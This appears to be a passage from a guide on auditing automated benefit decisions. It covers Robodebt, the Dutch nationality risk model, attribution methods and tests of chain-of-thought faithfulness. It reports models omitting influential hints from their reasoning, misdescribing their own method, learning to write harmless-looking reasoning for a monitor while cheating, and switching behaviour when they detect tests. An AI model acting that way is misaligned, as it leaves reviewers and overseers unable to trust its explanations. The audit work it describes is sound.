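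The annual figure in the example is accurate, so a check of data quality alone would have passed it. But answering the legal question requires the fortnightly figures, which are missing. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* records evidence to a Senate committee that the agency had previously satisfied itself that a debt existed before it sent a notice, whereas under Robodebt recipients had to prove their innocence. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could therefore end up with a debt because the agency lacked information.

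Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Whiteford told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about the method in 2017. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging, according to a summary of the commission's report.

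The mismatch between the two records was still worth noticing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a very similar example. It recommends that when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, the system should alert a person and, where necessary, hand over the case. That person could then ask for payslips before anyone calculated a debt.

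### Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a fact that should not have counted, the applicant's nationality, rather than a missing decisive fact as in Robodebt. The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the use of nationality, which was one part of the affair, and published its findings in 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

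From 2013, the benefits department used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1 using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre. Each month, officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score and made a check more likely, and a check could delay payment and lead to requests for evidence. The officials couldn't see which indicators had raised the score.

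Nationality affects how an applicant meets the residence condition for this benefit. Dutch citizens meet it automatically, other EU citizens have to be registered with a Dutch municipality, and most other applicants need a valid residence permit. The authority therefore accepted that the department needed to know an applicant's nationality to award and pay the benefit. But it objected to using nationality in the risk model, because "Dutch or not Dutch" ignored the registrations and permits that determine whether a foreign applicant qualifies.

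The authority described a better indicator that would combine the three ways of meeting the condition: Dutch nationality, EU nationality with municipal registration, or another nationality with a valid permit. A Polish mother registered in Utrecht would satisfy it just as a Dutch mother would. In the department's model, the Polish mother would have got a higher risk score than the Dutch mother even if their applications were otherwise the same.

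This objection held even if non-Dutch applicants carried a higher risk of mistakes, as the department's director said they did. Under European human rights case law, only very weighty reasons can justify treating people differently because of their nationality, and the department had to supply them. It did not, and the authority found the practice discriminatory. The department had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer improved the model's predictions.

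Officials also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. In January 2014 they retrieved the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied since the start of 2013. In their own summary, they reported no link between nationality and abuse and suggested that a shared location was a more likely connection.

The department also stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which had no bearing on their entitlement. In May 2018, it still held this information on more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Associated Press (2020) reported that the tax office had targeted people for investigation because they held two nationalities. The authority found, however, that the risk model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch. For the fraud searches, the authority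 could not rule out that officials had also looked at second nationalities.

The investigation also shows why an assessor should ask for the system's actual list of inputs. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The department's director admitted in April 2019 that these statements were partly wrong and partly incomplete. The authority could establish whether the risk model used nationality because it obtained the scorecards, which listed every indicator and its points.

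### Testing what affects the result

A list of inputs doesn't show which ones affect a result, so an analyst has to test them. If the data are in a table, the analyst can remove one column, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. A quicker method, permutation, is to shuffle the column so that each claimant gets someone else's value, then run the existing model again. A large fall in accuracy means the model relies on that input.

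A small fall in performance after shuffling an input is harder to interpret. If the benefits office records both a claimant's postcode and the distance to the nearest job centre, shuffling one leaves most of the same information in the other, so both may look unimportant. Shuffling can also create impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement pension. An input that determines the result in only 20 of 10,000 claims may barely affect the average. Feature attribution, which divides a single score among its inputs, can help to find those 20 claims, but its results also need checking.

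Accuracy is also the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep a forbidden input. The Dutch department in effect applied a removal test when it retrained its model, and it kept nationality as an input for as long as doing so improved the predictions.

Another approach is to change one fact in a case and leave the rest alone. This works for free text as well as tables, which matters now that language models read letters and case notes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect treatment, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding typing errors. They asked four language models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed something like a laboratory test. The alterations shifted the advice about managing at home by about 7 to 9% on average. More colourful language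 had the largest effect, about 13%, and extra blank spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

People are susceptible to this too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of medical cases to 36 medical students and four language models. Changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. But the students reacted more than the models when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary, recommending fewer tests and referrals and more care at home.

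The result for summaries matters for any office where software summarizes files for reviewers. A summary can leave out or play down the fact that should decide the case, and a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell. The percentages may not hold for current systems, since both experiments used GPT-4 and other models of its generation. Students may also respond differently from experienced doctors.

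Changing one fact reveals only the effects that the tester thought to look for. The altered version may also differ in other ways, especially if software rewrote it. In both medical experiments, a small language model changed the gender and style, so some of the measured effect could come from its other edits. The tester should run each version several times, in a new conversation each time, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. *Same Facts, Different Updates* adds a single sentence to a medical allocation case and finds that the set-up of the test affects how models respond.

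A tester can also add a fact that should make no difference. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave language models 24 shopping tasks in which the only correct answer was the cheapest product that met all the stated requirements. They then added reviews of packaging, appearance and other features outside those requirements. Across five models that anyone can download, the probability of choosing the wrong product more than doubled. It rose by 13.5 percentage points when the wrong product failed a requirement and by 8.1 points when it merely cost more. Praise for the wrong product made the models 19 points more likely to choose it and criticism made them 17 points more likely, so most of the influence evidently came from the mention itself.

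Zheng and colleagues found larger shifts when models made 24 everyday workplace choices between a more and a less cautious option, such as whether to keep extra supplies in reserve. This time they tested eight models, including the newer commercial systems GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7. The models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. An account of failures lowered that by about 25 percentage points, and an account of successes raised it by about 25. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the account of failures lowered it from 50% to less than 1%.

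These shifts are larger than those in the shopping tasks, but they are weaker evidence of error. The task had no correct option, and someone who had just read about shortages might reasonably want more supplies in reserve. Zheng and colleagues did not run the shopping tasks on the commercial models, so it is unclear how often irrelevant reviews would lead those models to a clearly wrong choice.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. In a triage task, relevant information shifted the choices of nearly all the models more than twice as much as irrelevant information in the same grammatical form. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which separated the two only when it reasoned before answering. Irrelevant information still had significant effects.

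Reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, since it made one model in Zheng and colleagues' experiments more susceptible. An instruction to read critically reduced the effect of bad news by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of good news. An office that uses a language model would do better to control what goes into the file.

The benefits office could run a version of this test by adding a complaint about its waiting room to 50 closed files and comparing the results. Unchanged results would suggest that such complaints don't affect decisions, but a claimant's accent or spelling might still affect them. A system that ignored the entire file would also pass, so the office should also change a fact that ought to matter, such as a month's earnings, and check that the result changes.

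These experiments cannot detect a fact that never reached the file. To find such gaps, the assessor can give an experienced official only the legal question and the type of case, and ask them to list the facts needed for the decision. The official then checks the file for what is missing. The list should be written first because a thick file can easily look complete. For a Robodebt case, the list would have started with earnings in each fortnight, and the official would have found only a total in the file.

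Such a list can miss what is unusual about a particular claimant. An official may also share the office's habits, so it helps to get a second list from someone outside the office, such as a welfare adviser. Even if the file contains everything on both lists, the system may not have used it all.

### European rules on input data

The GDPR contains the most general rules on input data. Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. The data must also be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the authority noted that data minimisation required the administration to delete the information on dual nationality.

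The AI Act divides responsibility for the data used in high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Article 10 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 26(4) applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

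Once these duties apply, the benefits office's software supplier will be responsible for the past claims used to train the model, and the office will be responsible for the earnings records it enters. Neither article clearly requires a complete file on each claimant. A system that only carries out rules written by people, like the averaging in Robodebt, would probably not count as AI under the Act. A claimant in the EU would get more help with their own file from the GDPR's requirements that personal data be adequate and accurate, and from the duty in administrative law to consider everything relevant.

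Collecting as little data as possible can prevent an office from judging a case fully, so data minimisation should not be read that way. Even a small file is inadequate if it lacks a fact the office needs to answer the legal question. Robodebt's annual total involved less data than a year of payslips. The indicator that the Dutch authority preferred also needs more information than the one it rejected, because it adds registrations and permits to nationality.

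Gathering enough information can still conflict with protecting privacy, because nobody knows in advance which document will prove decisive. If the benefits office asked all 10,000 claimants for their bank statements, it would see how thousands of people spend their money in order to resolve a few hundred cases. It could instead ask everyone for their monthly earnings, request bank statements only when two records conflict, and let claimants add anything they consider important. This reduces the intrusion for most people but concentrates it on those the office selects, so a biased selection would also require some groups to reveal more about their lives.

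An auditor also needs sensitive information to check for that bias. To find out whether a model flags foreign claimants more often than others, the auditor has to know who is foreign. The office could keep nationality in a separate audit file that neither the model nor the reviewer can access. It would still need a lawful reason to keep that file and a date for deleting it.

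## Checking that the explanation matches what the system did

When software flags a claim in the benefits office, it might display "undeclared earnings" as the reason. The claimant may have left €40 off her form, but the software may have flagged her claim mainly because she had recently changed bank accounts. The reviewer would then check the earnings, find the €40 and stop the payment without learning the main reason for the flag.

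Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. An assessor can't establish it just by reading the explanation carefully, because a reason such as "undeclared earnings" sounds equally plausible when it is false. The assessor has to change something, such as a fact in the file or the model itself, and check whether the output and the explanation respond as they should. Which change to make depends on how the office got the explanation.

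### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. Suppose a scorecard gives 40 points for undeclared earnings, 20 for a missing payslip and 15 for a late form, and flags claims with 50 points or more. A claim with undeclared earnings and a late form gets 55 points and is flagged, and anyone can check the sum. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules are just as easy to follow. A generalised additive model is a little more complicated, because each factor has a curve instead of a fixed number of points. For example, the first €500 of undeclared earnings can add more to the score than the next €500. But the model still adds up the contributions, and an analyst can draw every curve.

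A scorecard's explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. It may still be hard to use if the scorecard has 300 lines. The model can also contain a bad rule, such as giving points for a postcode, but people can see the rule and object to it.

### Dividing a score among its factors

A model that combines hundreds of decision trees is too complicated to read, so analysts use a separate method to explain its individual results. One of the most common methods is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is based on a formula Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. SHAP treats the factors in a case as the members and the model's score as the gain.

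Let n be the number of factors, S any group of them that leaves out factor i, |S| the number of factors in that group, and v(S) the score when only the factors in S are present. The attribution for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every such group S, including the empty one. The second bracket is the rise in the score when factor i joins the group. The first bracket gives each rise its weight, so that φᵢ is the average rise over all the orders in which the factors could join.

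Suppose the benefits office tries out a small model that scores claims from 0 to 1 and flags those scoring 0.50 or more. Factor A is undeclared earnings and factor B is a recent change of bank account.

| Factors present | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | No |
| A alone | 0.30 | No |
| B alone | 0.20 | No |
| Both | 0.60 | Yes |

With two factors there are only two orders. If A joins first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and if it joins after B, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.60. The attribution for A is therefore

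φ_A = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30

and the attribution for B is

φ_B = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.20.

The two attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the score with both factors and the score with neither. The table shows that A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, and that the remaining 0.20 appears only when the two occur together. The formula gives half of that remainder to each factor, so a reviewer who sees only the attributions can't tell that the combination mattered.

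Real cases also require choices that the example avoids. Most models can't run with a factor missing, so the software fills in a substitute value, usually from other people's cases. Suppose a score rises by 0.05 for every €1,000 of savings and a claimant has €6,000. Her savings get an attribution of 0.20 when compared with a group averaging €2,000 in savings, but only 0.05 when compared with a group averaging €5,000. Both figures are correct, so an attribution means little unless the office also states the comparison group. In addition, 30 factors form more than a billion groups S, so the software often estimates the result from a sample of them or uses shortcuts suited to a particular type of model.

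LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the complicated model with a simple one near the case in question. The software creates many altered versions of the case and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the factors, to the results, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily, and reports the weight of each factor.

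The example has only four versions to fit. If they all count equally, the best-fitting sum gives A 0.30 and B 0.20, the same as the Shapley attributions, although it is off by 0.05 on each of the four scores. If each missing factor halves a version's weight, the figures become 0.33 and 0.23 for the same model, because the analyst has changed the definition of "close". With many factors, the software also draws its altered versions at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations.

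### The change that would cancel the flag

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The analyst decides which facts may vary and how to measure the size of a change. Software then searches for the smallest change that moves the case across the decision threshold.

In the example, removing A leaves a score of 0.20 and removing B leaves 0.30. Both are below 0.50, so removing either factor cancels the flag. The claim would therefore have passed without the change of bank account, but someone who read only the attributions might reasonably think that the change mattered less and that the undeclared earnings would have led to a check anyway. Subtracting B's attribution of 0.20 from the score of 0.60 gives 0.40, but the real score without B is 0.30.

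Attributions and counterfactuals differ here because an attribution divides up the rise in the score, while a counterfactual concerns the result, which also depends on the threshold. If the office lowered the threshold to 0.25, removing A would still cancel the flag, but removing B no longer would. At 0.15, the office would have to remove both to cancel the flag. The attributions would stay at 0.30 and 0.20 throughout, because the threshold isn't in the formula.

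A counterfactual is also easier to check, because the analyst can change the fact, run the model again and see whether the flag disappears. But a true counterfactual can still mislead, because a case often has many of them and somebody chooses which to show. The office could tell the claimant about the earnings and leave out the bank account. It could also offer a change that nobody can make, such as being ten years older. And if a person makes the final decision, a counterfactual about the flag doesn't show what that person would have done. What explanation the office must give the claimant is a separate legal question.

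### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model can explain itself in ordinary words. Its chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and reasoning models are language models trained to write this text at length. The chain of thought may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, though it is easy to read it that way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not enough on its own to explain a model's answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how these guide the result, even if it doesn't report every internal calculation. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it used something like a look-up table for adding "something near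 36 to something near 60" alongside calculation. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the look-up.

The answer and the method the system described were both correct, so nobody would have noticed from the text that the explanation didn't match what the system did. Barez and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is built into current language models, because they process information along many paths at once while the text can follow only one. Much of the evidence comes from smaller models, so it may not fully apply to the largest ones.

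The practice they criticise is common. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 research papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. The medical sample is small, but a hospital that buys a system whose chain of thought is treated this way may get a diagnosis with a textbook justification that had no part in producing it.

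A doctor might still find the justification useful, because they can check it against the patient's test results and reject the diagnosis if the justification doesn't hold up. A judge can likewise assess an argument without knowing how the lawyer came up with it. But the doctor has to do the checking, and checking won't reveal whether the system also relied on something irrelevant.

### Deleting, randomising and comparing

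If an explanation names the factors that produced a score, replacing those factors with typical values should change the score more than replacing others. Suppose the office replaces the two highest-ranked factors in each of 100 flagged claims, and 70 flags disappear. When it instead replaces two other factors chosen at random, 15 disappear. The explanation method has evidently found factors that affect the flags. If the figures were 20 and 15, the method would hardly be better than choosing factors at random.

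A correct explanation can still do poorly on this test, because overlapping inputs and impossible combinations can distort the results, as they do with shuffling. Deleting steps from stated reasoning raises the same problems. Barez and colleagues describe a model that worked out the square root of 144 and still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may not have used that step, or it may have used it but had another way to reach the answer. When an edit does change the answer, the cause may be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

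Randomising the model is a cruder test, but it can rule out a method altogether. The analyst replaces what the model has learned with random numbers and generates the explanations again. If the explanations depend on what the model learned, they should change a great deal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a result supposedly depends. Some methods produced nearly the same picture for the random model as for the trained one. They were tracing the outlines in the image, which look convincing whatever the model does. A method that passes this test is sensitive to the model, but its explanations may still be wrong.

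An office can also run two explanation methods on the same cases. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree about which factors matter most, and that data scientists tend to settle these conflicts by rules of thumb. Two methods can disagree without either having failed, because they can answer different questions. In the two-factor example, SHAP ranks A above B, while the counterfactual treats them as equally necessary. If both methods are meant to answer the same question, the analyst can test them by deletion. If the choice is left to personal preference, the office may pick the explanation that makes it look best.

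Agreement is not conclusive either, because SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on real people's data but switched to a harmless rule when the data looked artificial. The explanations then showed mostly the harmless rule. An office with reason to distrust its supplier should therefore test with real files with a single fact changed, since these are much harder for software to recognise as tests.

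### Planting a hint

For stated reasoning, the most common test is to plant a hint. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful account should mention that. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the resulting measure, which comes to

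share mentioned = (switches to the hinted answer where the explanation credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

The design of a hint test affects how much its result can show. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that suggest wrong answers, and only on questions that the model gets right without them, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model guessing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

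The benefits office could take 200 closed files that its language model correctly assessed as in order and add a note to each: "A colleague thinks this claim is irregular." Suppose the model now calls 60 of them irregular, and its explanation cites the note as a reason in 24 of those, or 40%. The other 140 files are left out of this percentage because the note didn't change their results. Even if the model cited the note in all 60 cases, those results would still be wrong, so the office would have to correct the model's tendency to follow unsupported opinions as well as its explanations.

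### Results for reasoning models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions to test whether models would mention the hints in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out such a hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation should not be taken as a sign of a faithful one.

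Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on the model's size.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but claims about their own answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The second figure is a concern for any office whose software can see previous decisions about a claimant, since an old decision in the file works in much the same way as a claim about an earlier answer.

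DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so it isn't evidence that the model became more faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the definition matters by scoring the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them, and adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised the figure to 82.6%. A single, stricter judge found it in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when the panel was added, but seventh under the single judge.

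Much of the disagreement concerned the professor's opinion. In 883 cases, the second method accepted a mention of the professor, but the strict judge found that the reasoning did not present the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer. The reverse happened twice. Reasoning such as "The professor thinks C, but let me work it out myself" does mention the professor, but it is quite misleading if the model would never have chosen C without the professor.

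These figures concern the models' thinking text, which many products don't show. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked separately at the final answers that users see. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the final answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers in these cases contained such words. Searching for words is crude, since a text can include "evaluation" without referring to a hint about grading. But the gap is too large for such errors alone to explain, and a reviewer who gets only the final answer would miss most of what the thinking text reveals.

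In these tests the hint came in the question, but an office's system gets most of its information from files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models, some with more than a trillion parameters, signs of a user's preferences, such as emails that suggested conservative politics. They then checked whether the answer leaned toward the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer. The answers followed the preference about half the time.

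Every model's reasoning recorded that decision less often when the text was returned by a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less informative when the model had to infer the preference from raw documents instead of reading a summary. Telling the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source reduced the gap in unrecorded influence between tool and message for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap shrank mostly because they began to leave out more of what they took from the message.

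The experiment studied how a model adapts to a user's politics, which differs from obeying a wrong hint, and it gave the model the tool's result instead of letting the model request it. Still, the experiment is a good reason for an office to plant its hints in the case file, where a real irrelevant remark would appear.

Reasoning models do better than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, 7%. But OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less useful to a reader trying to detect problems.

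### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too harsh because it counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process has to leave things out, and what remains may be true.

The study tested three small models, and at least 80% of their explanations were classed as unfaithful under the hint test. It then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and another made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For some models, more than half of the failed explanations passed one of these tests, which suggests that the stated steps affected the answer even though the text left out the hint.

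Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question. One model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a data tag or a mark beside the answer. The researchers take the first result as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, and don't claim that all stated reasoning is faithful.

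Their objection is a good argument against using the hint test as the only measure of a model. It is less helpful to a reviewer assessing a decision, who gets one explanation rather than 16. If the colleague's note changed a claim's classification from regular to irregular, an explanation that truthfully discusses the claimant's earnings but omits the note leaves out what the reviewer most needs to know. For the reviewer, it hardly matters whether we call that explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

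The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested ordinary questions and found models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, using different reasoning for each. An office can check for this by reversing a question. If a model answers yes to both "Did the job end before the claim began?" and "Did the claim begin before the job ended?", at least one set of reasons is a rationalisation or a mistake.

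A supplier that knows about these tests can train its model to pass them. According to Barez and colleagues, models rewarded for reasoning that satisfied a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while they continued to cheat. Zaman and Srivastava fear that models trained to mention hints might do so without describing the rest of their reasoning any better. The office should therefore write its own hints and keep them secret from the supplier.

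### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then reproduce the model's results in every case and the organisation could use it in place of the model. Some explanations must therefore be wrong. If a method correctly explains 90% of the benefits office's 1,000 flags, 100 claims come with a wrong explanation and nobody knows which.

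Rudin argues that opaque models usually aren't much more accurate than readable ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She cites three short rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they count sex against young men and can question whether a court should allow that, although being able to read the rules doesn't settle the question.

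The first step of the argument is strongest against methods that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual describes the effect of one change in one case, and the office can check it by running the model with that change. It can be entirely true without being a substitute for the model, but it gives the reviewer much less information than a scorecard would.

The usual reply to Rudin is that some tasks need complex models. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing, and no scorecard can cover every way a claimant might describe losing a job. For tabular data, recent evidence largely supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An opaque model may still do better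 on a particular dataset, so an office has to compare models on its own cases.

For language models, there is a trade-off between readability and performance. Barez and colleagues, who also favour research into readable designs, describe models in which developers forced most of the internal connections to zero. Researchers could trace the remaining connections more easily, but the models performed worse. A model of this kind would have to be much larger to match an ordinary model's abilities, which is currently impractical.

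An office that processes letters can often split the work into steps that are easier to check. For example, a language model extracts the date on which a job ended and shows the sentence it comes from, a person compares the two, and a scorecard or a legal rule uses the date. The office still can't see how the language model found the date, but it doesn't have to trust the model's explanation because it can check the date in the letter. This doesn't work when the decision depends on an overall impression, such as whether a witness is credible. The language model can also miss facts, so someone has to read a sample of the letters in full.

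### Accepting or rejecting a method

An office can use the following procedure before it lets reviewers rely on an explanation method. The office needs a separate test to find out whether the explanations improve the reviewers' decisions.

1. **Write down the question.** "Which factors raised this score compared with a typical claim?" calls for attributions and a stated comparison group. "What would have cancelled the flag?" calls for counterfactuals. Reject a method that answers some other question, however good it is.
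2. **Try a readable model first.** If the facts fit in a table, compare a scorecard or additive model with the opaque one on cases that neither has seen. If the difference in errors is too small to matter to claimants, use the readable model. There is then no separate explanation to test.
3. **Test the method where the answer is known.** Build a dummy model that flags claims only for a missing payslip and see whether the method names the payslip. Then randomise the real model. Reject the method if it misses the payslip or if its explanations stay much the same after randomisation.
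4. **Test it on real cases.** Set a pass mark, neutralise the named factors in at least 100 flagged claims, and compare the result with neutralising random ones. For counterfactuals, make the stated change and run the model again. A single failure there is a fault to investigate, since the statement was simply false.
5. **Repeat the explanations.** Use a new random sample and another reasonable comparison group. If the top factor often changes, reviewers should not treat it as the reason for the flag.
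6. **Plant hints if the explanation comes from a language model.** Put them in the case file and score the text that reviewers actually see. Hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average in Young's models, so 200 files might yield 40 to 90 usable cases. If the explanation credits the hint in 45 out of 50, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. If the method fails, reviewers may use the text as a list of claims to check against the file, but the office should not record it as the reason for the result.
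7. **Test again after every change to the model.** This includes updates that the supplier makes without being asked, because the explanations may get worse even when the results do not.

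## Checking that explanations help reviewers decide better

Suppose the benefits office's explanation method passes all of these tests, so the screen shows "undeclared earnings" only when they raised the score. Reviewers may still make the same decisions as before. They may even wrongly stop more payments, because a stated reason makes every flag look better founded. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, someone has to compare reviewers' decisions with and without them.

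### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

An explanation helps a reviewer if it leads them to accept correct outputs more often and wrong outputs less often. Researchers call this pattern appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

The careful reviewer in the benefits office accepted 90% of the correct flags (450 of 500) and 20% of the wrong ones (100 of 500). An explanation that changed these rates to 95% and 10% would clearly help. One that changed them to 95% and 30% would make the reviewer more trusting but no better at telling correct flags from wrong ones.

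Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and w the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If most outputs are right, almost anything that makes reviewers agree with them more often will raise accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Everyone received recommendations from the language model GPT-5.1, and half also received its written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the recommendations were right.

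Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. At the same rates, the gain would have been only 1.2 points if half of the recommendations had been right, and accuracy would have fallen slightly if a quarter had been right. Even the most accurate group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, which was less often than the recommendations were right, so its members would have done better to accept every recommendation without reviewing it.

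### Why satisfaction, trust and agreement mislead

Suppliers often report that users like their explanations. Researchers also ask users for their opinions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. An office needs to know whether reviewers can use a screen, but reviewers' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

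In one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence barely changed. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

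People can also find an explanation helpful because it has persuaded them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed some participants a language model's full reasoning text. When participants rated this text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

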